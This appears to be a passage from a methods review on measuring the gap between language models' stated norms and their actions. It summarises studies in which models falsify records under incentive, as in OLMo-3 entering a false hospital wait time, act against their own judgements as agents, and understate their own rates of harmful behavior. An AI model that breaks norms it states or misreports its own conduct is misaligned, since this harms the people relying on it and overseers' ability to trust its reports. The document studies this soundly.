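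$$R_1=\frac{0.348}{5-4\times0.348}\approx0.096$$

Hung's own projection for one instrument with five repeats is also 0.096. The observed correlation with even a perfectly measured behavior could then be at most $\sqrt{0.096}\approx0.31$, compared with 0.59 for the full set of five instruments. With one repeat instead of five, the coefficient for one instrument is 0.051 and the cap is 0.23. Each repeat is itself a score built from several answers, such as 30 forced choices.

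These caps apply only to whether a model's departures from the common ordering of outcomes predict similar departures in its behavior. They come from five models, and answers to norm questions could be more reliable. They also assume that nothing specific to the instrument also affects the behavior. If the behavioral test resembled a forced choice, forced-choice answers could predict it better than the 0.31 cap allows, because both would share the effects of that format.

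Other studies estimate reliability by splitting one data set into halves. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) randomly splits the respondents to a human survey into two groups, correlates the groups' average ratings across societies, and uses the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full sample. Even a model that gave each society's true average rating would correlate with the survey at only about 0.90, because the survey averages contain noise. The paper estimates the reliability of the model ratings in the same way and divides each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

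Estimating attenuation can also rule out noise as the explanation for a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) tested whether irrelevant context affects the same questions in different models. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, every model's pattern of changes had an estimated reliability of at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have appeared as at least 0.22. The observed correlations were near zero, and the paper concludes that the models really differed in which questions the context affected. The same argument could apply to a gap study in which norm answers and actions were both reliable but hardly correlated with each other.

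Errors in the estimated reliabilities carry over into the corrected correlation. With an observed correlation of 0.20 and reliabilities of 0.27 for the norms and 0.50 for the actions, the corrected value is 0.54. If the true reliability of the norms were 0.15, the corrected value would be 0.73. Citing an earlier review, Schumacker also cautions in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that the correction doesn't improve the measures themselves and that corrected values aren't suitable for significance tests. Schumacker advises reporting corrected values above 1 as 1.

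### When half the flip rate is the wrong number

The rule of half the flip rate depends on the answer and the action coming from the same distribution. A systematic format effect breaks this assumption. Suppose a forced choice makes the model call the deletion forbidden 90% of the time, while its free-text answers and its actions both follow a standard that rules the deletion out only 60% of the time. Repeated forced choices disagree 18% of the time, so the researcher would expect a joint rate of 9%. But she would find

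$$0.9\times0.4=36\%$$

even though the model acts exactly as its free-text answers would suggest.

Comparing the two formats reveals more instability, but half of that figure is still wrong. The forced choice and the free-text answer disagree 42% of the time, and half of that is 21%. Nearly all the disagreements run in one direction, with "forbidden" in the forced choice and "allowed" in free text. If $a$ is the probability of "forbidden" in the norm format, $b$ is the probability that the agent refrains, and $F$ is the probability that two independent draws, one from each, disagree, then

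$$\Pr(\text{says forbidden, does it})=\frac{F}{2}+\frac{a-b}{2}$$

Here that is 21% plus 15 points. If the norm format were the permissive one, with $a=0.6$ and $b=0.9$, the same 42% disagreement rate would produce a joint rate of only 6%. In the null model, $a$ equals $b$ for every norm, so the second term is zero and $F$ is the flip rate between two askings.

Biemer gives a more general equation for the expected disagreement between two measurements A and B. In the notation used here, for a single norm,

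$$F=V_A+V_B-2\rho\sqrt{V_AV_B}+(a-b)^2$$

where $V_A=a(1-a)$ and $V_B=b(1-b)$ are the random variances and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. In the example, $0.09+0.24+0.09=0.42$. The correlation is zero if the measurements come from separate contexts. If the researcher asks twice in one conversation and the model tends to repeat itself, $\rho$ is positive, and half the flip rate will understate the noise. With $\rho=0.5$ and two equivalent wordings, she would see only half of the flips.

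Flips can be strongly one-sided. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the prompt's structure in their Reddit study, flips that cleared the narrator outnumbered the reverse by more than four to one.

To separate systematic differences from noise, a researcher can check whether a mismatch stays with the same item when the wording changes. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, does this for probability judgements. Seven models estimated the probability of a claim directly and also estimated the separate probabilities from which it can be calculated, all in separate calls. The residual is the difference between the direct and the calculated estimate, in log-odds. On a subset of items, Potash asked everything in three wordings and computed

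$$\text{persistent}^2=\text{mean of }\bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\sigma^2}{3}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is an item's average residual over the three wordings and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between wordings. The subtraction is necessary because an average of three noisy values is still noisy.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average residual, 0.26, when Potash used only one wording. The persistent part was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. Without the subtraction, they would have looked much more alike, at roughly 0.33 and 0.40. Potash concludes that GLM's inconsistency is mostly instability, while Gemini's judgements really conflict. However, the intervals overlap (0 to 0.25 for GLM and 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini), so the difference between the models is less certain than the estimates suggest.

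For a gap study, the residual would be the difference between how often the model calls an act forbidden and how often it refrains from that act. Mismatches caused by noise would appear on different norms as the wording changed. A mismatch that stayed on the backup norm under every wording could be a real gap or an effect of the format all the wordings share, and we can't tell which from a calculation within one format.

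Flip rates from questions with more than two answers need converting to two-answer rates before they go into any of these formulas. The null model has only two outcomes, "forbidden" and "allowed", to match an agent that either breaks a norm or keeps it. In the Reddit study, a change from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is at fault" counts as a flip, although the narrator is to blame in both cases. Edits to the story flipped 12.4% of verdicts, but 42% of those flips left the narrator's blame unchanged, so the two-answer rate is about 7.2%. Half of that is 3.6%, compared with 6.2% using the published rate.

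No single factor converts five-way flip rates to two-way rates for every model. Averaged over all eleven edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 72B had similar five-way flip rates, about 12% and 13%. But only 28% of GPT-4.1's flips changed whether the narrator was blamed, compared with 78% of Qwen's, so their two-way rates were roughly 3% and 10%. These rates are still not quite the right input for estimating the gap, because the study compared each new verdict with the majority of three earlier ones instead of a single earlier one, and some of the edits added new information.

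Reblitz-Richardson reports both kinds of flip rate for the same judgements. Under paraphrase, the model's greedy judgement moved to a different option in 30% of scenarios but crossed between violating and non-violating options in only 20%. Many of the other changes must have been between an honest option and a neutral one, such as asking for an extension. Half of the 20%, or 10%, corresponds to the null model, but only if the paraphrases moved judgements equally often in both directions.

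## Do published gaps survive a change in how the norm is asked?

Most published studies that report a gap between what models say and what they do ask about the norm in only one way. If the gap shrinks or disappears when researchers ask differently, it is weak evidence of whether the model acts on its norms. Many of these studies also ask about broad values, such as truthfulness or security, rather than whether a particular action is wrong, which makes the models' answers harder to compare with their behavior.

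### Letting the model say "it depends"

The most direct test is in *Mind the Gap*, which changes the answer options but keeps the values and dilemmas the same. It covers 24 models and 16 values. Each model first compares every pair of values in the abstract, in both orders. The share of comparisons each value wins determines its place in the stated ranking. The model then chooses between two actions in each of 3,000 written dilemmas. A choice counts as a win for every value behind the chosen action and a loss for every value behind the other. An Elo rating, as used in chess, turns these wins and losses into a second ranking. The gap is small if the two rankings correlate strongly.

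| Options when comparing values | Options in the dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Two | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Two, plus "equal" and "it depends" | Two | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Two, plus "equal" and "it depends" | Two, plus "equal" and "it depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

The same model can appear to follow its stated values fairly closely or hardly at all, depending on the options. The options also affect whether more capable models appear more consistent. Among 16 models with a published capability score, the score correlated with consistency at 0.58 in the middle row of the table, but at −0.20 and −0.04 in the other two rows.

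Both rankings leave out neutral replies, which made up between 48.2% and 100% of the stated answers, depending on the model. With 240 ordered pairs of values and five wordings, each model gives 1,200 stated answers, and each value appears in 150 of them. About 78 comparisons per value remain if 48% of the answers are neutral, and seven or eight if 95% are. The paper excludes a model from the correlations only if more than 99% of its answers are neutral, which would leave one or two comparisons per value.

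The remaining comparisons aren't a random selection either. Suppose a model states a preference between privacy and another value only when the other value is creativity or adaptability, and it prefers privacy both times. It states a preference between truthfulness and each of twelve values, and prefers truthfulness eleven times. Privacy then ranks above truthfulness, by 100% to 92%, although it has beaten only weak opponents. Elo ratings account for the strength of opponents, but *Mind the Gap* uses them only for the dilemmas.

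The paper attributes the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 to removing weak or undecided comparisons. That is plausible, because forcing a choice between two values that the model treats as equal adds noise to the ranking. However, the question wording may have changed along with the answer options. The forced-choice condition reproduces an earlier protocol with questions such as which value is "more important to uphold", whereas the four-option prompts ask which value should take priority when the two conflict. If the forced-choice condition kept the earlier wording, some of the rise could come from the new question.

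A correlation over 16 values is also imprecise. If we treat the values as a sample from a larger set, the 95% interval is roughly −0.3 to 0.6 for a correlation of 0.2, and 0.3 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.7. The rise in the correlation across models is better evidence.

The near-zero correlations in the last row don't show that models ignore their values. When most replies on both sides are neutral, few comparisons remain to rank the values by, and the noisier rankings move any correlation towards zero. Noise wouldn't make correlations negative on average, but with only 16 values it could do so for some models by chance.

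The researchers also put each model's own ranking into the system prompt and told it to follow that order strictly. This rarely raised the correlation and consistently lowered it for the Claude models. The scoring may be part of the reason. When an action expresses several values, a low-ranked value gets a win for appearing beside a high-ranked one, so even if a model followed its ranking perfectly, its scores would not match that ranking exactly. We don't know the highest correlation such a model could reach, so we can't say how large a gap 0.7 represents.

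*Mind the Gap* uses greedy decoding and argues that its rankings therefore reflect real propensities instead of generation noise. But the rankings can still change with the wording, and the paper doesn't report how well they agree across its five wordings.

### A stated principle and a concrete case

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, define the gap as a departure from a principle the model has stated. They ask a general question, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, in 11 wordings. They treat the share of answers that support a principle as its stated probability. They then describe concrete situations and count how often the model's choices follow the same principle. Across 23 general questions and 124 situations, the two shares differed on average by 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral replies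 to about 84% of the general questions, although the format allowed only two answers, so Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

The reported averages ignore the direction of each difference, so chance alone would make them positive. Suppose a model follows a principle with probability 0.8 in both general questions and concrete situations. With 11 general answers and about five situations per question, the two shares would still differ by about 0.17 on average. At a probability of 0.5, they would differ by about 0.21. The reported averages are clearly larger, so chance does not fully explain them, but they exceed what chance would produce by much less than 0.37. For some questions, chance is not a plausible explanation. On one question about risk, the difference for GPT-4.1 was 1.00, meaning every general answer supported the principle and no concrete choice did.

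It is harder to say whether context or wording causes the excess. Within a set of situations, Gu and colleagues change one factor at a time, such as the number of people at risk, the role of the decision-maker or what other people have chosen. If the choice changes between two such situations, that factor is the likely cause, provided the choice would have stayed the same if the first situation were repeated. But the gap is between answers to a general question and choices in a situation, and these prompts differ in many ways at once, including length, viewpoint and often answer format (yes or no versus A or B). The 11 wordings cover only the general question, so the study can't show how much rewording alone would change the choices in the situations. One of the factors changed within the situations is also wording itself, as when "100 individuals are saved" becomes "200 individuals die"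 in a group of 300.

Other factors change the facts of the case, so a different choice may be consistent with the principle. GPT-4.1 said that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and it steered a car into one person to spare five but refused to steer into two people to spare five. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a departure from the principle, but the model had been asked only about one life for five. Someone who weighs the number of deaths against the wrong of actively killing could accept the first trade and reject the second.

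Some of the general questions ask how people behave, not how they should behave. One asks whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. GPT-4.1 said yes, chose the more attractive partner when playing Peter, and chose the richer one when playing Kate. That is good evidence that the name affected the choice, but the model had not said how anyone should choose.

Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between the two sets of shares. It averaged 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini, and they conclude that context affects GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more than Gemini's. The divergence is calculated from the same shares as the simple difference, so it adds no information about internal reasoning. It also depends heavily on the small constant (0.001) they add to avoid dividing by zero. For example, if all 11 general answers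 support one principle and half of the choices support the other, the divergence is about 1.2 with their constant but would be about 0.7 with a constant of 0.01.

### Questionnaires compared with advice

*Knowing But Not Doing* compares answers to a psychological questionnaire with choices in everyday dilemmas. Ten models rated how well 40 short descriptions fitted them, which gave a score for each of ten basic values, such as security and tradition. They also answered 15,000 four-option questions built from 3,000 Reddit posts. Each option was an action written to express a different value. The correlation between the models' questionnaire scores and how often they chose each value was only 0.32 on average. For 47 American participants, who answered about 110 of the four-option questions, it was 0.41.

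Unstable questionnaire answers are unlikely to explain the low correlation between questionnaire scores and scenario choices. Each model completed the questionnaire ten times in each of five wordings, with the items in random order. The scores varied more between wordings than the choices did (a standard deviation of 9.3% of the mean, compared with 2.5%), but the study averaged the scores over all five wordings. A Chinese translation also produced nearly the same scores, with a correlation of at least 0.954 for every model. If we take 0.954 as the questionnaire's reliability, correcting for it raises the correlation with choices only from 0.32 to 0.33.

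The correlation of 0.32 is uncertain because it is based on only ten values. If we treat those values as a sample, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. Testing ten models hardly reduces this uncertainty, since their scenario choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 between every pair.

A better explanation is that the questionnaire and the scenarios measure different things. In one scenario, a separated parent is upset that the other parent will introduce their son to a new partner without discussing it first. One option is to propose a meeting to clarify what they had agreed, and another is to insist on being consulted about all future plans. A model could recommend the meeting because it is the most useful advice, regardless of which value that option was meant to express.

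The human results support this explanation. Participants' average questionnaire scores correlated with the models' at 0.91, and their average scenario choices at 0.99. Since people's results were so similar to the models' on each instrument, the weak correlation between the two instruments probably comes from the instruments themselves. A mismatch between them also doesn't break a norm, because a model that gives tradition a low rating and then suggests respecting a family tradition hasn't done anything it called wrong.

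In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked models to write advice instead of choosing from a list of options. In each of 4,941 scenarios, a model first stated whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral towards each of the same ten values. It then wrote the advice, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning, and other models labelled the values expressed in the text. The alignment score measures how well these labels match the stated ratings, weighting the three ratings equally, and 1 is a perfect match. The table gives results for 500 scenarios.

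| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Rakshit and colleagues found in a preliminary check that rewording the rating question had little effect (answers were 92.27% consistent), so they used one wording from then on. The check used GPT-4o-mini, which isn't among the four models in the table, but if those models respond similarly, wording can't explain most of the difference between their scores and a perfect 1. The labelling is a larger source of error, since it agreed only moderately well with human annotators (kappa of about 0.62). If the three labels were equally common, that kappa would correspond to about 75% agreement, which is still too high for labelling errors to lower a perfect score to 0.45.

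The difference in format is a bigger problem. Advice that doesn't mention security counts as neutral about it, which is a mismatch if the model had said that security should be encouraged. Few people would cover ten values in a piece of advice. Rakshit and colleagues also built a system that rewrote GPT-4o's advice to fit its stated ratings, using the same labelling method to find mismatches. After two rounds, the score rose only from 0.45 to 0.58. More rounds might have raised it further, but a score of 1 doesn't seem a realistic standard for ordinary advice.

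The comparison between immediate and reasoned advice is more reliable because it uses the same stated ratings for both. Random errors in the ratings would tend to shrink a difference between them and are unlikely to create one. Reasoning lowered the score by about 0.04 in three models and raised it by 0.02 in Gemini 3 Flash. The drops may mean that reasoning makes the advice match the stated values less closely, or only that reasoned advice mentions fewer of those values.

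### Taking the pressure away

Reblitz-Richardson compares each gap with a baseline from the same scenario. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the gap described in the previous section was 19%, counted by majority, compared with 10% in versions of the scenarios without the incentive to break the norm. That 10% includes any gap caused by the change of viewpoint, unstable judgements or the reasoning before each judgement. On the 100 scenarios with both measurements, the incentive added 10 percentage points, but the interval runs from 0 to 19. When the system prompt ordered the violation, the gap rose to 58%, so the method can detect a large gap.

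The probabilities of the answer letters give a more precise result because they can change even when the majority answer doesn't. Reblitz-Richardson used them to test whether unstable judgements explain the gap, setting progressively stricter requirements for a judgement. The last column shows how much the incentive added to the difference between the violating option's probability when the model acts and when it judges.

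| Required of the model's judgement | Scenarios | Added by the incentive, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Stable on the original wording | 136 | 5.4 (2.1 to 8.6) |
| Also the same majority view across four wordings on whether to violate | 127 | 6.3 (3.0 to 9.6) |
| Also the same option in all four wordings | 67 | 7.9 (2.9 to 12.8) |

If unstable judgements were the main cause of the gap, it should shrink as the requirements tighten. It didn't, which is evidence against that explanation. Reblitz-Richardson emphasises that the gap grows, but this is less certain, because the intervals overlap heavily and the selection may contribute to the growth. The four judgements used to select the scenarios also supply the judging probability, so scenarios in which all four happened to favour an acceptable option have a judging probability that is too low, which inflates the gap. Subtracting the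 matching scenarios without the incentive doesn't remove the inflation, because they were not selected in this way. When counted by majority, the strictest test was inconclusive (5 points, with an interval from −3 to 23).

In a later comparison, Reblitz-Richardson also removed the difference in reasoning, so that models answered with a single letter both when judging and when acting. The 586 scenarios were not selected based on any model's actions.

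| Model | Added by the incentive, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.8 (2.0 to 3.6) |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.8 (0.8 to 2.9) |
| Tulu 3 | 0.1 (−0.7 to 1.0) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.1 (−1.1 to 0.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.8 (−2.3 to 0.9) |

Two of the five models therefore have a detectable gap even when the formats match. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 started from the same pretrained model and differ only in how it was later trained to be an assistant, yet only Llama has a gap. A flaw in the scenarios that affected all models alike would have produced a gap in both. One model might still react more strongly than the other to the same wording, but this would explain Llama's gap only if the wording had a larger effect when the incentive is present.

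These effects are far smaller than the 19% in the selected scenarios, partly because of how those scenarios were selected and partly because the gap measured without the incentive has been subtracted. The best-controlled evidence that models act against their own judgement is therefore a shift of two or three percentage points in small open models choosing from a written menu.

### From written choices to tool use

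Jaipersaud and Creager found that changing the response format from labels to tool calls can change a model's choice. A gap between two written answers may therefore poorly predict the gap in an agentic episode.

The study by Strakhov and Claude comes closer to testing an agent, because the model acted by calling a tool. Reblitz-Richardson reports that the study's reversals went in both directions, with the model less interventionist when acting in 48.5% of them and more interventionist in 36.5%. With about 167 reversals, that is roughly 81 against 61, a difference that would occur by chance about one time in ten if the choices were independent. The pattern is close to what noise alone would produce, although a real shift towards caution may contribute. Reblitz-Richardson also cites a 2024 study by Shao and others, in which models answered questions about privacy norms better than they respected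 those norms as agents.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often 12 model configurations showed a behavior under different conditions, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects or breaking a policy while using tools. They used nine evaluations, several of which involved tools, and then asked each model to predict its own rates. Predictions based only on a description of the situation had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the measured rates. The correlations were 0.01 and 0.08 in two tests of tool-using agents that must follow a policy, and 0.19 in a test of agentic misalignment.

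Random error doesn't explain these low correlations. Blandfort and Pawar found that the predictions were consistent between the two halves of the data, and they estimated the highest correlation that noise in the measured behavior would allow. The best way of asking models about themselves, which showed them the exact test questions, reached a correlation of 0.24, typically about a quarter of that maximum. In the tests with tools, however, the models saw only how an episode began, so they may have predicted poorly partly because a long interaction is hard to foresee.

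A correlation near zero doesn't necessarily mean that the models gave contradictory answers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject. Correlation is undefined when the predictions never vary, so Blandfort and Pawar score it as zero. A model that states a firm norm in every case but breaks it in some could therefore score zero.

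The level of the predictions matters more for a gap study. Models understated their rates by 19 percentage points on average, and by 42 points on PropensityBench, a test of misuse under pressure. Random errors can't explain this understatement. They would leave the average prediction unchanged, or raise it when predictions are close to 0%, because a rate can't go below zero.

The size of the gap did depend heavily on whom the question was about. When Blandfort and Pawar asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself, the predicted rates of harmful behavior rose by 15 points, which removed most of the understatement. The two questions have different meanings, so the change isn't simply measurement error.

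Even so, predicting behavior is different from stating a norm. A model can say that deception is wrong and also correctly predict that it would sometimes deceive. A wrong prediction shows that the model doesn't know how it will behave, whether or not it follows its norms.

### Comparing the controls

All six studies appear to collect the two sides of the gap in separate prompts, except in tests that deliberately show the model its earlier answers or record. Separate prompts avoid carry-over effects, which Gu and colleagues warn about. The studies differ much more in their other controls.

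| Study | Wordings of the stated question | Answer formats | Check on the stated answers | Could random error in them explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Gap* | 5 | Same in two of three conditions | Greedy decoding; no agreement between wordings reported | Cannot tell |
| Gu and colleagues | 11 | Both two-option, but often yes/no against A/B | Share of answers across wordings | Not on average, but context and wording are mixed |
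| *Knowing But Not Doing* | 5 | Ratings against four options | Repeats, wordings and a translation | No, but the difference in instruments could |
| Rakshit and colleagues | 1, after a check of several | Ratings against free text | 92% consistency in another model | Probably not, but the difference in format could |
| Reblitz-Richardson | 4 | Same menu; reasoning also matched in one comparison | Repeats, wordings and scenarios without pressure | Not on the probability measure; unclear by majority |
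| Blandfort and Pawar | Several, tuned on separate data | Predicted rates against behavior | Agreement between halves of the data | No, but these are predictions, not norms |

Repeating and rewording the norm question could therefore show how much of the gap in *Mind the Gap* comes from unstable rankings. It would do little for *Knowing But Not Doing*, where the questionnaire is already reliable but measures something different from the choices. None of the six studies compares reworded norm answers with a tool-using agent's actions on the same norms, which is the comparison that matters most to people worried about agents.

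### Large violations of clear norms

Despite these problems, large gaps on clear norms are hard to attribute to unstable answers. In the null model of the previous section, a model breaks a norm as often as it would permit the act when asked. If a model forbids falsifying hospital records in all of 20 randomly chosen wordings, it would probably permit falsification in less than 14% of all wordings (the upper 95% limit). With 60 out of 60, the limit is about 5%. If the model then falsifies records in half of its episodes as an agent, instability can account for only a small part of those violations.

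One of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios comes close to this case. Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and a wait below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. OLMo-3 judged that she should enter the true figure, but when acting as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Whether instability can explain this gap depends on how firm the judgement was. Reblitz-Richardson calls a judgement stable if the greedy answer also has a majority among eight sampled answers, so five in eight would be enough. Five honest judgements in eight and 12 honest actions in 32 could easily come from the same disposition, but eight honest judgements in eight could not.

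A firm answer can still reflect systematic error, but this is less of a worry for norms that hardly anyone disputes, such as the one against falsifying records. A model should reject falsification whether it is asked for a rating, a forced choice or a free-text reply, and a researcher can check whether it does. Exceptions are also less of a concern than they are with backups, because it is hard to think of an ordinary fact that would make it acceptable to record a false waiting time.

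The argument is much weaker when violations are rare. Agents took the shortcut in only 5.1% of runs in *Instrumental Choices*, and the incentive added less than three points in Reblitz-Richardson's matched comparison. At a violation rate of 5%, even 60 unanimous answers barely rule out instability. Capable agents that usually follow the rules are the hardest case, because a small real gap looks almost the same as a stated norm that changes in one wording out of twenty.

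## How should a study measure the norm side?

A study can reduce many of the problems described so far by asking the model more questions in a planned way. The design below collects 120 answers on each norm, spread over different wordings, answer formats and option orders. It also sets some answers aside to measure how often the model's answers contradict each other, regardless of how it acts.

### Fixing the norm and its wordings

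The question "May an agent delete a backup without approval?" is too vague to compare with an episode. The researcher could start every prompt with the same short description, in which an AI agent maintains a company's server, the disk is nearly full, one file is an old backup with no newer copy, and nobody has approved its deletion. She then asks whether the agent has the authority to delete the file, which is separate from whether deleting it would be wise or wrong. The description and the episode have to match, so if the episode's workspace contains a newer copy or a written policy on backups, the description has to include it. She also decides in advance what counts as a violation in the log. For example, a command that deletes the file before anyone approves would count, but moving the file to another disk would not.

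She then writes six wordings.

| Wording | Answer that forbids the deletion |
|---|---|
| Is the agent allowed to delete the backup without approval? | No |
| May the agent delete the backup before anyone has approved it? | No |
| Does the agent have the authority to delete the backup on its own? | No |
| Is the agent forbidden to delete the backup without approval? | Yes |
| Does the agent need approval before it deletes the backup? | Yes |
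| Is deleting the backup off limits to the agent until someone approves? | Yes |

In half of the wordings, a "yes" means the deletion is forbidden, so a model that tends to say "yes" to everything will look divided rather than strict or permissive.

People who didn't write the six wordings should check that the wordings are equivalent. The researcher could ask them to answer all six under each of three assumptions: the agent has the authority to delete the file, it doesn't, or it does but deleting the file would be a mistake. If a wording gets a different verdict from the others under any of these assumptions, she replaces it.

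Reviewers who check whether an edit keeps the core conflict need to see the whole prompt. In the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, both reviewers judged that every edit they checked had kept it, but they checked the stories, not the changed question and labels that came with some of them.

A single faulty prompt can make a model look far more sensitive to wording than it is. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* tested five prompts on MMLU questions. One prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter and produced many cut-off replies. Without that prompt, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

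### Six thousand calls

The researcher puts each wording in two formats, a choice between "yes" and "no" and a seven-point scale from "clearly no" to "clearly yes", with the midpoint recorded as undecided. She presents the options in both orders and repeats every prompt five times at the temperature and reasoning setting that the agent uses. With 50 norms, this makes

$$50\times6\times2\times2\times5=6{,}000$$

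calls per model. Each call starts in a fresh context, separate from the agentic episodes, to prevent carry-over effects.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* used an early version of this design, with three question templates, two option orders and repeated sampling at temperature 1.

The cost depends mostly on how much the model reasons. At the average tokens per reply that Madur measured, the 6,000 replies would take about 0.2 million tokens for Claude and 16 million for Qwen. Hung ran one full repeat of every prompt before starting the next, which is a sensible precaution because a study that runs out of money then loses a repeat rather than some of its norms.

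Both formats list the possible answers, so they may agree just because they are similar. Asking the same six wordings in free text, five times each, would add 1,500 calls. The researcher should score those replies with more than one model and have people check a sample. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* analysed safety ratings and found that the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and the wording of the judge's prompt for less than 0.5%.

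Four of the six wordings, with 80 answers per norm, determine which norms the model is counted as holding. The other two, one from each half of the table, provide 40 answers per norm for the re-asking baseline, which is how often the model calls an act "allowed" after its answers to the first four wordings have classed it as forbidden. Using the same answers for both would make the baseline too low, because a norm qualifies partly by having few "allowed" answers. Averaging over all nine ways to hold back one wording from each half keeps the result from depending on one pair.

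### Why more repeats are not enough

Repeats are the easiest thing to add, but they reduce only one kind of error. Simplifying the variance formula in *Hidden Measurement Error* to one format and one option order, the average share of "forbidden" answers over $N$ norms, $W$ wordings and $R$ repeats has the variance

$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2_{N}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{W}}{W}+\frac{\sigma^2_{NW}}{NW}+\frac{\sigma^2_{R}}{NWR}$$

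The four terms stand for differences between norms, shifts that a wording causes in every norm, shifts that it causes in particular norms, and random variation between repeats. Only the last term contains $R$. The table uses invented but plausible variances (0.08, 0.002, 0.02 and 0.058) to compare ways of allocating 1,500 calls, a quarter of the budget.

| Norms | Wordings | Repeats | Calls | Standard error of the average over norms | Standard error for one norm |
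|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 30 | 1,500 | 6.4 points | 15.5 points |
| 50 | 6 | 5 | 1,500 | 4.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 50 | 30 | 1 | 1,500 | 4.1 points | 5.2 points |
| 250 | 6 | 1 | 1,500 | 2.7 points | 11.5 points |
| 50 | 6 | 500 | 150,000 | 4.5 points | 6.1 points |

Collecting a hundred times as many repeats barely changes the error of the average. Adding norms reduces it most, but at a fixed budget this leaves fewer answers for each norm, which makes it harder to tell whether the backup norm itself is stable. Adding norms also can't correct for a wording that shifts all of them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks scored by a language model, where adding questions doesn't correct for a judge that favours one system throughout.

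Measured data show a similar pattern. Hung projects that using ten instruments once each would give a reliability of 0.347, about the same as using five instruments five times each (0.348), with 40% of the measurements. *Hidden Measurement Error* reports an MMLU analysis in which asking each question three times in one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same number of calls to add questions first and then wordings. Didenko and colleagues cite another analysis in which increasing repeats from 1 to 20 raised reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

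A study still needs some repeats. *Ask Which, Not How Good*, which uses three runs, points out that a study can't calculate its own noise floor from a single run. Didenko and colleagues also mention the argument that a single deterministic answer hides low-probability behavior. Five repeats are enough to calculate a noise floor across 50 norms, but not to find an answer that the model gives once in a thousand times.

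The number of wordings a study needs is less certain. The 2.7% for MMLU comes from questions with correct answers, though trivial edits to moral dilemmas also had little effect in the Reddit study. A pilot with ten norms would take 1,200 calls. If answers hardly differ across wordings in the pilot, the researcher can use fewer wordings and more norms.

### Resampling norms

The 6,000 answers are not independent, because they cover only 50 norms. If 80% of them forbid the act, the usual formula, which assumes independence, gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. With the variances above, differences between the norms alone give a standard error of 4 points, nearly eight times as large. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing model evaluations, cites an earlier finding that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for repeated sampling of the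 same item.

The simplest remedy is a bootstrap over norms. The researcher draws 50 norms at random, with replacement, from her 50, so some appear more than once and others not at all. She keeps all the answers and episodes for each norm drawn, recalculates the gap, and repeats this 10,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Chetvergov and colleagues resampled situations in the same way, also 10,000 times.

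The right interval depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is larger because the questions are themselves a sample. The claim that a model breaks norms it states is usually about the wider population.

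Resampling only the norms leaves out the uncertainty that comes from wording. *Hidden Measurement Error* tested nominal 95% intervals based on one judge model and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time, because more data narrowed them around a biased average. Six wordings are too few to resample with much confidence, so the researcher should also report the gap for each wording separately.

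Fifty norms may be too few to detect a small gap between the agent's violation rate and the re-asking baseline. If that gap has a standard deviation of 15 points across norms, a study would need about 200 norms to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 3 points.

### What to report

For each norm, the study should publish how many of the 120 answers were "forbidden", "allowed", undecided and unusable, broken down by wording, format and order. Unusable answers are often concentrated in one format. In Hung's study, models gave usable answers 71.9% of the time when asked for exchange rates, compared with 92.3% when costs were described in words. Chetvergov and colleagues treat unreadable replies as missing and make no claim about a model unless at least 80% of its replies are valid in every collection of situations. If reordering the options changes a model's choice between its own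 answer and a prewritten one, they score the pair as zero and keep it in the average. Dropping such pairs would make the model look more decisive than it is.

A study should report the noise floor next to the flip rates for wording, format and order, and measure all of them as the rate of disagreement between two single answers. It should report the gap in at least two rows, as in this invented example.

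| Norms | Number | Held-back answers that say "allowed" | Episodes with a violation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
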